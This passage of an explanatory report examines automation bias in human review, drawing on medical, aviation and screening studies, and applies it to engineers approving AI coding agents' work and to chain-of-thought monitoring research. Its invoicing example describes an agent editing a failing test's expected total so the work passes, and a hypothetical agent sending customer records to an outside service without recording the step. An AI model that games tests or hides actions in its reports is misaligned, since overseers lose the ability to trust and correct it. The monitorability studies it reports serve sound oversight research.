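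A larger study published in August 2026 found that experienced doctors were harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes how Orson Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. When the tool gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while that of primary care physicians held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu's explanation is that experts can test the tool's reasons against what they already know, while novices treat those reasons as part of the evidence.

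Physicians also deferred more to the tool when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when it came with an explanation. An engineer reviewing an agent's work is usually in the same position. They see a finished change and an explanation of it before working out their own idea of how to solve the problem. An engineer who knows that part of the program well may be more like the experienced physician, while one who has never opened those files may be more like the student.

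These studies found different results, but they also used different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### When the machine also chooses the evidence

Another study suggests that people can go wrong even when they read the evidence and think about it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. For each question, they first answered unaided, then saw a language model's answer along with passages the system had retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, which they were told to do separately from judging whether the answer seemed correct,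 and then gave a final answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system was useful overall. But Chanda and colleagues also looked at the 48 decisions in which the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one passage supported the model, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did.

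Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive passages, so the physicians' judgement of the passages may not have caused them to switch. Physicians already inclined to accept the model's answer may have been quicker to see support for it, or the passages may have been more misleading in some cases than in others. The gap is very large, but 48 decisions is a small number.

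These physicians do not fit any of the three routes well. They had opened the evidence, and the task required them to assess it. They did not have to discount contrary passages, because the passages they saw seemed to agree with the model. The problem was that the system had selected those passages. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, the nitrogen flow reading came from a separate instrument, and anyone who took it in had enough information to reject the diagnosis.

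A reasoning trace is more like the retrieved passages than the nitrogen flow, so even a careful reader may find only material that supports the model's conclusion.

### What opening a trace proves

Suppose the agent in the invoicing example has left a full trace. On the third page, the agent writes that it will change the total that the failing test expects. The review software records when the engineer opens the trace and how long it stays open.

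If the engineer approves the change after reading only the summary, the log will show that they never opened the trace. This failure is the easiest to detect and the one that a mandatory click would prevent.

An engineer who takes the second route opens the trace and scrolls to the end. The sentence about the test appears on the screen, but the engineer has read many like it that day and notices only that the agent dealt with a failing test. Asked that afternoon, the engineer might say that the agent had fixed the rounding and the test now passed. Similarly, the programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied sometimes produced evidence of a defect and failed to recognise it.

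Discounting would look different to the engineer but would leave the same log. In this case, the engineer notices that the agent has changed the expected total, assumes that the company must have adopted a new rounding rule, and approves. Sometimes that guess will be right, but the engineer is wrong to treat it as established without checking the company's documentation, which would settle the matter.

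The engineer might even ask the agent to justify the edit. If the agent quotes a real passage from the documentation about rounding that applies only to another currency, the engineer is in much the same position as Chanda's physicians. The log would then record an unusually thorough review, with a question, an answer and a source that the engineer opened and read.

The log in AutoCAMS was far more informative than a log of clicks on reasoning traces. It recorded each reading separately, and the researchers knew exactly which readings were necessary. Even so, they could not use it to tell the 11 students who opened everything and erred from those who opened everything and caught the fault. With a reasoning trace, opening several pages of text may count as a single click, and nobody has marked in advance which sentence the reviewer needs.

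Reading time adds a little evidence about how closely someone reviewed a trace. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down when the readings stopped making sense, so a reviewer who spends the same 40 seconds on every trace, however strange it is, is probably not reading closely. A long reading time is much weaker evidence of close reading, because the reviewer may have left the trace open while answering a message. Manzey and colleagues had to stop the simulation and ask their students what they had taken in.

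## Why people miss what the system does not mention

A wrong instruction gives a person something to check. The AutoCAMS students who ordered the wrong repair had a diagnosis and could open a reading that contradicted it. When a machine misses a fault and reports nothing, the screen looks the same as it does when all is well. The evidence may be on a gauge or in a file, but nothing directs the person to it. To catch such faults, the person has to search without a prompt, including the many times when there is nothing to find.

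### Events that the aid did not announce

In Skitka's joystick experiment, the aid gave six wrong instructions and also failed to announce six events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The 40 students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), while the 40 who did the same tasks without it missed 0.18 (3%). Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing, so the students had not reacted at all to the events they missed.

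Every student with the aid correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges and the map were accurate. The students also underestimated how reliable the aid's alerts were, as they had with its instructions. On average, they believed the aid failed to announce about one event in five, but they still did not watch closely enough to catch the few it missed.

The aid was useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Someone who saw only those totals would keep the aid and might never learn that it had created a new kind of error.

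Professional pilots also make omission errors, despite their experience. In the 1998 study in which every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, pilots missed about 55% of the failures that no alert announced. They faced different events in a different simulator than the students did, so the figure does not mean that pilots are worse than students.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether training or a partner would help. Some of the 144 students worked alone and others in pairs, with both members responsible for watching. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But the lesson had no measurable effect on how many unannounced events they missed, and having a partner did not reduce either kind of error. A likely explanation is that trained people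 know to check when an instruction appears, but nothing prompts them to check when an event is unannounced.

### Cancers without a mark

The absence of a warning can also affect how people interpret something they have seen. In breast screening, film readers examine X-rays called mammograms and decide which women to recall for further tests. Some use software that marks possible abnormalities. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers do when the software misses a cancer.

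The researchers assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly. For 11 of the others it had marked only the wrong areas, and for the remaining 9 it had marked nothing. Twenty readers judged the mammograms with the software's output beside them. All had used the software in an earlier trial, and the researchers did not tell them that it would miss far more cancers this time.

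These readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with around 80% in usual practice. The researchers had not planned a comparison, but the result was so low that they gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software. They wanted to know whether the software had misled the first group or the cancers were unusually hard to see.

Both explanations were partly right. Readers recalled 46% of the cancers the software left unmarked when they worked without it, and 21% when they worked with it. For cancers where the software marked the wrong area, the figures were 66% without it and 53% with it. Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was, and based on their answers the researchers classed six of the cancers as probably invisible on film. Excluding those six raised the rates for unmarked cancers to 54% without the software and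 33% with it, so the gap remained.

The researchers designed the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with the software may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. They recalled 81% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 90% in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance, and they also recalled slightly fewer healthy women. But general reluctance does not easily explain why the gap between the groups was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers, 13 for wrongly marked ones and nine for correctly marked ones. A lack of qualifications is also an unlikely explanation, since the group with the software included 12 radiologists and the other group six.

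Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways a missing mark could mislead. Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly. Or they may have seen something suspicious and taken the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless, although the designers meant the software only to draw attention to areas worth examining. The study did not record where readers looked, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

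The earlier trial offers some support for the second explanation. Its readers judged the same cases with and without the software. When they were unsure about a healthy woman without it, they tended to move towards not recalling her with it, so the reassurance was useful in those cases.

It was also reasonable, up to a point, for the readers to find a missing mark reassuring. The software put about two marks on an average case, many of them false alarms, so a film with no marks stood out. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two unmarked cancers, alongside six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had learned that a missing mark was a good sign, and they had no obvious way to discover that it had become a much weaker one.

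The software missed two thirds of the cancers in the new set, but some readers did not notice the change. Only ten returned a questionnaire about the set. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

The clinical review *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites a finding that automation bias is strongest when a machine labels a case as normal. Such a label is slightly different from no output at all, but the two are close in practice. A reader who has learned that unmarked films are usually normal may treat the absence of marks as a finding that the film is normal.

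### Missing advice compared with wrong advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the two kinds of failure. Participants ran a simulated process-control system and diagnosed its faults. A control group worked without an automated aid. For the others, the aid worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice.

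Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Participants who lost the aid took longer to reach a diagnosis and were somewhat less accurate. The experiment measured only the aid's first failure. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) says people handle the first failure worst because they do not expect it.

The difference probably arises because someone who has no diagnosis knows that they still need one, so they start looking for it, though late and perhaps out of practice. A wrong diagnosis makes the task seem complete. The students in Skitka's study likewise followed wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events.

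In some settings, a system's silence may still be as dangerous as wrong advice. Participants in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues were used to receiving advice and could probably tell that it had stopped. But an unmarked mammogram looks the same whether the patient has no cancer or the software has missed one. A reasoning summary that omits a step is even more misleading, because it reads fluently and seems complete. An engineer can easily take the invoicing summary's line about passing tests as advice to approve, so the summary may cause the same kind of harm as wrong advice.

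### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the position error to a cable on the roof of the bridge.

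The ship had left Bermuda for Boston about 34 hours earlier. Within roughly an hour of departure, the cable came loose from the GPS antenna. Without satellite signals, the receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and compass heading, a method called dead reckoning. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which were slowly pushing the ship west.

The receiver did signal the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on showed "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen. It was in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them while on watch. Yet they had read the ship's coordinates from that same screen every hour, much as some of the AutoCAMS students opened a reading and did not take it in.

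Nothing changed at the main console. The receiver marked its data as invalid with a code, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that code. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions and steered by them. The map on the radar screen kept showing the ship on its planned track.

Two safeguards appeared to confirm the map. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same speed and compass data, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The captain also required officers to plot the position by hand on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the map too.

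The ship carried independent sources that would have exposed the error. A second receiver used Loran-C, which relies on radio stations on land, and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The officers regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified to comparing the two receivers twice on the last afternoon and finding them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks. The depth alarm was still set to zero, the harbour setting, instead of the usual three metres. At three metres it would have sounded several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding.

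The crew could see more evidence from the bridge that evening. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the expected time and place, could not identify it by eye because of the glare, and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer, who took over at eight o'clock, never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes, and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

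The GPS had worked well for more than three years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have stopped seeing a need for a second source. They had also learned what a GPS problem looked like from earlier voyages, when a poor signal had made the map jump about and had usually set off the loud position alarm. This time the map was steady and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB connected this with a pattern that the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry described in 1980, in which people start to rely on a backup alarm instead of the instrument it was meant to back up.

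The NTSB blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment as well as the officers. Its account also describes two different problems. The first is the omission error that Skitka measured. For most of the voyage, an officer at the console saw no sign of trouble, and to find the error would have had to walk to the chart room and compare two receivers for no particular reason. The second problem is closer to discounting. By the last two hours, the second officer had several reasons to doubt the map but trusted it anyway, a mistake that is easier to condemn now that we know what the red lights were.

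### An independent source and a reason to consult it

To find a fault that the machine does not mention, a person needs a source of evidence that does not share the machine's error and a reason to consult it. The officers of the Royal Majesty had the Loran-C receiver but, for most of the voyage, no apparent reason to use it. The position alarm and the paper chart agreed with the system but added no independent evidence. In Skitka's experiment, both groups had the same accurate gauges, but only the students without an aid knew that nothing else would alert them.

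Reviewers who meet this condition can still miss errors. The mammogram readers had the films, and finding cancer was their job, but the software had reassured them. The second officer had the lookouts' reports but had been reassured by the map.

People may need less of a reason to check an independent source if it stays in view. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft towards another one nearby. The radar screen showed the traffic only from above. Half of the participants also had a display that showed it from the side, with each aircraft's altitude, and they coped much better with this first failure.

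Wickens presents the result as evidence for "transparency", a term that covers both showing people the data a machine is working from and explaining what it is doing. The side view showed people the data, so the experiment supports giving a reviewer the underlying evidence. It gives little indication of whether a written explanation from the aid would have helped.

In the invoicing example, the engineer has several apparent checks that are not independent. Rerunning the edited tests is like relying on the position alarm, which compared two figures from one source. Asking the agent to confirm the work is sound, or asking for a second summary of the same trace, is like copying GPS coordinates onto a paper chart.

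The list of changed lines is a better source because version-control software produces it by comparing the old and new files, regardless of what the agent mentions. The engineer could also run the original test against the new code and see it fail.

The engineer could check all of this as easily as the officers could have checked the Loran-C receiver, but nothing in the summary prompts the engineer to look. The review software could provide that prompt by flagging every change to an existing test. The engineer would then know which line to read without being suspicious of the agent or even especially alert.

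Such a flag covers only the faults that somebody foresaw. Engineers who get used to it may also start to treat an unflagged change as safe, as the readers did with unmarked films, and an AI monitor that raises no alert could have the same effect. That inference would be sound only if the flag caught nearly everything that matters.

In other cases the list of changed lines would not help either. Suppose the agent had sent a file of customer records to an outside service while looking for the rounding error, then fixed the code correctly. If the model never wrote that step down, or the summarising model cut it, the engineer would see a correct fix, a valid test and a plausible summary. The evidence would be in a log of the agent's network traffic, which an engineer approving a one-cent correction would have little reason to open.

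## When skipping the check makes sense

An engineer who approves a one-cent correction without opening the agent's network log is usually making a sensible choice. Occasionally the engineer will miss something serious in the log. That alone does not show carelessness, because someone who judged the risk perfectly and had other work to do would also miss some faults.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to complacency research in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, and should look least often at whatever is least likely to go wrong. Even someone who does this will miss some faults that come and go between looks. To show that a person was complacent, a researcher therefore has to work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often, not just count the faults they missed. *Complacency*, an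 article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

### How often to look at a gauge

Moray and Inagaki took their standard from the theory of sampling signals, which John Senders had applied in the 1960s to people watching dials. If a signal never changes faster than W cycles per second, about 2W evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. A pressure reading that takes at least a minute to swing up and back therefore needs two looks a minute, and one that takes at least an hour needs two looks an hour. Moray called people complacent if they look less often than the best rate and sceptical if they look more often.

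In the flight simulations of Parasuraman and colleagues, each engine fault lasted ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught about a third of the faults, and participants with constant automation did catch 33%. The match may be a coincidence, but someone could check at regular intervals and still miss two faults in three. Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on how much each glance hurts performance on the joystick and fuel tasks, and on how much harm a missed fault does.

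The sampling rate doesn't account for either. It also applies to a signal that varies continuously, whereas many faults are single events that give no warning. People don't follow a fixed rate either way. On a panel of dials, they look more often at a pointer that is moving fast or is close to its limit. A reasoning trace has no rate of change that could be used to calculate how often to read traces.

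*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* dealt with part of this by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Comparing the model with data from earlier experiments gave mixed results. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in ways that carried a higher penalty, which suggests that they were doing something wrong. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and the paper treats this as inconsistent with complacency. The improvement counts more clearly against the idea that carelessness grows with experience, since people can improve and still check too little. The best strategy in the model was also the same however reliable the automation was, which fits poorly with the view that people should look less at a reliable machine, at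 least in this simulation.

### Comparing actual checks with necessary ones

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey responded to Moray's demand for a standard. They used AutoCAMS and its list of necessary readings to score each of 23 engineering students from zero, for no attempt to verify a diagnosis, to one, for opening everything on the list.

While the aid's diagnoses were correct, the students opened 60% of the necessary readings on average, even though the experimenters had explicitly warned them to cross-check. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, most of them followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the necessary readings before it occurred, compared with 49% for those who missed it. The researchers measured the low checking before the error happened, rather than inferring it from the error as accident investigators often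 do.

This is a good but inconclusive reply to Moray. The list showed how much checking would make a diagnosis certain, and certainty may not have been worth the effort to a student with other tasks and an aid that kept being right. But each reading took only a click, and a wrong repair left the fault in place. The 89% figure is also rough, because only six students caught the error.

The same experiment suggests that people adjust their checking to the specific kinds of failure they have seen. During training, about half of the students had experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. In the test, these students opened about 19 readings a minute while everything seemed normal, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first failed to raise an alarm, 18% of them missed the fault, compared with 80% of the others. By the second such failure, the others had nearly caught up,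 and 22% of them missed it. But the training made no difference to how thoroughly students verified the aid's diagnoses, or to how many followed the wrong one, because it had never shown them a wrong diagnosis.

A general slackness would not produce this pattern. It looks more like reasonable learning from experience.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argued that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss faults, and that employers then turn to training and new procedures, which do not address all of the causes. For example, if an engineer skips checks for lack of time, a course on automation bias will not give them more time.

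### What one check is worth

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost and on what it is likely to save. An engineer should check a change when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, d is the chance that the check would find the fault, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from any study.

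Suppose that one change in 500 contains a serious fault, that a six-minute check catches 80% of these faults, and that each missed fault causes 40 hours of work. On average the check saves 1/500 × 0.8 × 40 hours, or 3.8 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, so the engineer should skip it. If a missed fault caused 400 hours of work, perhaps by corrupting a year of invoices, the check would save 38 minutes on average and the engineer should do it. The check breaks even when a missed fault causes 62.5 hours of work.

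An engineer who approves 60 changes a day for 250 days approves 15,000 in a year, and 30 of them contain a serious fault. Checking every change would take six hours a day. If the engineer has one hour, they can check one change in six. Choosing at random, they will catch about four of the 30 faults and miss the other 26. If each missed fault takes 40 hours of work, missing them is tolerable, because checking everything would take 1,500 hours a year and save only 960. If each takes 400 hours, the 26 missed faults take 10,400 hours, or about five years of one person's work.

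The engineer can do better by choosing which changes to check. Suppose a sixth of the changes touch payments or existing tests, and these contain half of the faults. Checking one of them is worth about 11.5 minutes, even when a fault wastes only 40 hours. The engineer would catch 12 faults a year instead of four by spending the hour on these changes.

All of this assumes the engineer knows p, which is rarely true. If 40 thorough checks find nothing, the fault rate could still be as high as one change in 14, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 500 would take about 1,500 clean checks, or 150 working days at ten checks a day, even if each check were certain to find any fault. A new version of the agent may then have a different rate.

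A check also helps the engineer decide how much to check in future, a benefit the rule leaves out. An engineer with a new agent should therefore check more than the rule suggests until they have some idea of its fault rate.

The value of d depends on what the engineer reads as well as how carefully they read it. In the invoicing example, the summary leaves out the edited test, so the chance of finding the fault by reading it is close to zero. Even with 400 hours at stake, a check that has a one in a hundred chance of finding the fault is worth only about half a minute. An engineer who knows that summaries omit such edits would be right to read the list of changed lines instead. An engineer who doesn't know this may spend six minutes reading the summary carefully, believing that d is 0.8.

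### When someone else bears the loss

The rule includes the whole loss, no matter who bears it. The reviewer bears all of c immediately, but most of L may fall on customers, on a colleague who repairs the damage, or on the employer months later. If the engineer would bear a tenth of a 400-hour loss, the six-minute check is worth 38 minutes to everyone together but only 3.8 minutes to the engineer, which is less than the check takes.

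An engineer who skips that check may have assessed the risk correctly and acted in their own interest, so urging them to concentrate will not help much. The employer can make the check easier, allow time for it, or hold reviewers accountable so that they bear part of the loss. The employer's incentives may be wrong too. A manager who assigns 60 approvals a day and leaves an hour for checking has in effect decided to let most of the faults through. If a developer of frontier models misses a dangerous fault, much of the harm could fall on people outside the company, so a developer that accounts for all of its own losses may still check too little.

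*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that participants whose payment was at stake spent 40% longer on their first decision, before seeing the AI's advice, and 10% longer considering the advice before their final answer. But the stakes had only a weak effect on whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Most of the slowdown came before participants saw the advice, and an engineer who opens a finished change together with its summary doesn't make a separate first decision.

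### Deadlines and reliance on advice

Under a deadline, each minute spent on a check is taken from other necessary work, so the rule implies that people should check less. Experiments have generally found that people under time pressure do rely more on automated advice, though the effect is often small and sometimes absent.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers had correctly told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

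Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of trials when they had two seconds to look and on 14.8% when they had ten. Much of this difference was sensible, since people were less accurate after a short look and had more mistakes to correct. Across all conditions, their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with the system's help. It would have been 92.3% if they had always followed the system, so they too often overruled it when it was right.

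They also accepted the system's answer too often when it was wrong. On the trials where the system erred, accuracy fell by 44% from its unaided level under the tightest limit and by 31% under the loosest. Hua and colleagues had predicted this difference, but it was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer on 33% of these trials, compared with 6.7% for those who had been definite. A tired engineer looking at unfamiliar code is more like the people who were guessing.

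In Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues' *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Some saw an AI recommendation with an explanation before deciding, and some saw it only after giving a first answer. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure over-relied more on recommendations that came first. An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timer on and off in five-minute blocks. People who had experienced the pressure behaved much the same way after it was removed. If that carries over to work, an engineer who gets used to hurrying approvals before a release may keep hurrying them afterwards, though five-minute blocks are weak evidence for this.

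Time pressure modestly increased reliance on AI advice in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology study. Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from zero (complete disagreement with the AI) to one (complete agreement), based on 280 assessments in each condition. Confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of five. People who relied more on the AI under pressure apparently did not feel less sure of the result.

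*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that time pressure increased people's reliance on an automated aid. It notes that some earlier studies used much stronger time pressure. The aid was also right only 85% of the time, and participants were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to rely on it when short of time.

None of these tasks involved reading several paragraphs of reasoning, and most put time pressure on a single decision. An engineer with 60 approvals to get through in a day, however, can spend longer on one change by rushing the others. The experiments make it likely that a tight queue increases reliance on an agent's account of its work, but they give little basis for estimating by how much.

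### A million lines in eleven days

Some projects have too much code for people to read in any plausible amount of time. Bun is a program that runs and builds JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the original had 535,496 lines and that the change replacing it added just over a million. The work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

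At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. To read every added line once within the 11 days, an engineer working eight hours a day would have had to read 191 lines a minute, or about three a second, without stopping or looking at the Zig original. At an assumed pace of one line every five seconds, which is probably optimistic for careful reading, the job would have taken 175 working days.

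Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the two languages side by side, but mostly supervised the process that produced it. For each agent that wrote code, at least two other copies of Claude looked for reasons the code was wrong. These reviewers saw the changed lines but not the writer's reasoning. Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies. When agents began to write suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than correcting the code by hand.

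The main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks on some platforms. Tests can replace much of a reviewer's reading. In terms of the rule, they take almost no effort from the reviewer per change and are likely to find the faults they cover. Unlike a human reviewer, they aren't affected by boredom or deadlines. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform, after confirming that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. The merge came before the full release, which left time to find faults before most users encountered them.

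The result supports Sumner's decision not to read everything. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, and Sumner estimates that the same work by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. But few projects are so well suited to this approach. People had written the test suite over years in a third language, so it worked unchanged on the new code. The old program also gave the right answer for almost any case in dispute. When an agent adds a new feature, it often writes the tests too, and those tests may be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the code. A test of an invoice total also would not reveal that the agent had sent customer records to an outside service.

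Even Bun's tests missed things. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation but not after it, all since fixed. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that Rust keeps in the version developers use for debugging but removes from the finished product, so only the released version failed.

Another regression came from a temporary value. The original program could track about 8.4 million long file names. The translation lowered the limit to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it and crashed. The agent had disclosed the shortcut in a code comment, which described the value as a stand-in until a later phase of the work, but the value stayed in place through the AI reviews and the tests.

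## What is lost between the model and the text an engineer sees

The agent that left a stand-in value in Bun described it in a code comment, where a careful reader could have found it. An engineer who relies on a reasoning trace can find a shortcut only if the model wrote it down and the sentence still appears in the text on screen.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It runs a large calculation to choose each token, but only the chosen token goes into the text. A detail in the request can therefore change the result without appearing in the chain of thought. A second model may then shorten the chain of thought into a summary, which can leave out more, and the engineer's software may show only part of that summary or none of it.

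### Planting a hint and looking for it

Researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's reasons from its internal calculations, so they give it a reason and look for that reason in the text. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers A the first time and C the second, the hint very probably caused the change. A faithful chain of thought, meaning one that states what led the model to its output, should then include that the hint played a part.

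Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) started from the 25% figure and extended the test to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 newer models in December 2025. Under ordinary instructions, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Among the models with a full set of trials, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

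The overall figure is not comparable with the Anthropic study's, and so does not establish a decline, because the Anthropic study counted only cases in which the model had used the hint, whereas Mehta counted every trial. A model that ignores a wrong hint and answers correctly can leave the hint unmentioned without omitting anything that affected its answer. Of the 3,008 responses in Mehta's trials that did not mention the hint, only 382 gave the hinted answer. Mehta also searched the responses for keywords, and responses from models such as GPT-5.2 do not include the raw chain of thought.

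When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta concluded that they had deliberately left the hints out, but this inference is weak because the question itself suggested that there was something to notice. In a separate experiment, when Mehta told models to look for hints, they reported one in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

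### Influences that nobody asked the model to hide

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models four kinds of task, each with an irrelevant detail added. They had an AI monitor read the reasoning for signs that the detail had made a difference, and counted only cases in which the model's behaviour had changed. The researchers told the monitor which detail to look for, which made the task easier than it would normally be.

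In one task, the models chose between everyday options such as two flights, and a detail such as a passing remark that people had criticised one airline's labour practices could change their choice. The monitor caught 16% of the changed choices. When the user explicitly told the model to act on the remark and not to reveal it, the monitor caught 62%, because the instruction tended to appear in the chain of thought.

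The monitor therefore did worse when nobody had asked the model to conceal anything. Much of what influences a coding agent is something nobody has asked it to conceal, such as an old comment in a file or a deadline mentioned in the request.

Results for coding were much better. The models wrote short programs and could choose which software library to use, and the added detail might be a colleague's preference. The monitor caught 93% of the switches from one library to another. But when Duzan and Cooper Stickland added an instruction like one a company might use to keep a model on topic, detection fell to 57%. A company could unintentionally make its agent's reasoning less informative this way.

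Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly treat an incomplete text as an unfaithful one. The model's calculation is spread across a network, and any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave most of it out. A text can omit the hint and still correctly describe the reasoning it includes.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know whether models mislead their users, but it is less helpful to the engineer in the invoicing example. A trace that accurately describes how the agent found the rounding error but omits the edited test gives the engineer no more warning than a false trace would.

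### When the model has to write it down

There is good reason to expect that a chain of thought will often contain what matters. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see, and build on them.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this by making the irrelevant detail harder to use. Instead of telling the models that an airline had treated its workers badly, they made the models work out which company operated the airline, which contractor that company used, and so on until they reached the firm that had broken the law. For the details they could rewrite this way, the share of changed choices that the monitor detected rose from 12% to 51%.

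Most of the models needed to write out their reasoning when the chain had six links. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the researchers could not be confident of this until the chain had 15 links. If that pattern continues, more capable models will be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

The most extensive evidence for reading the text is OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which covers 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Monitorability is how well a monitor, either a reader or a program, can predict a model's misbehaviour from its chain of thought and actions. Some of the evaluations add a hint, as above. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. The rest ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether a coding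 agent cheated.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these evaluations, scores each one by multiplying the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 85% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores about 0.77. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

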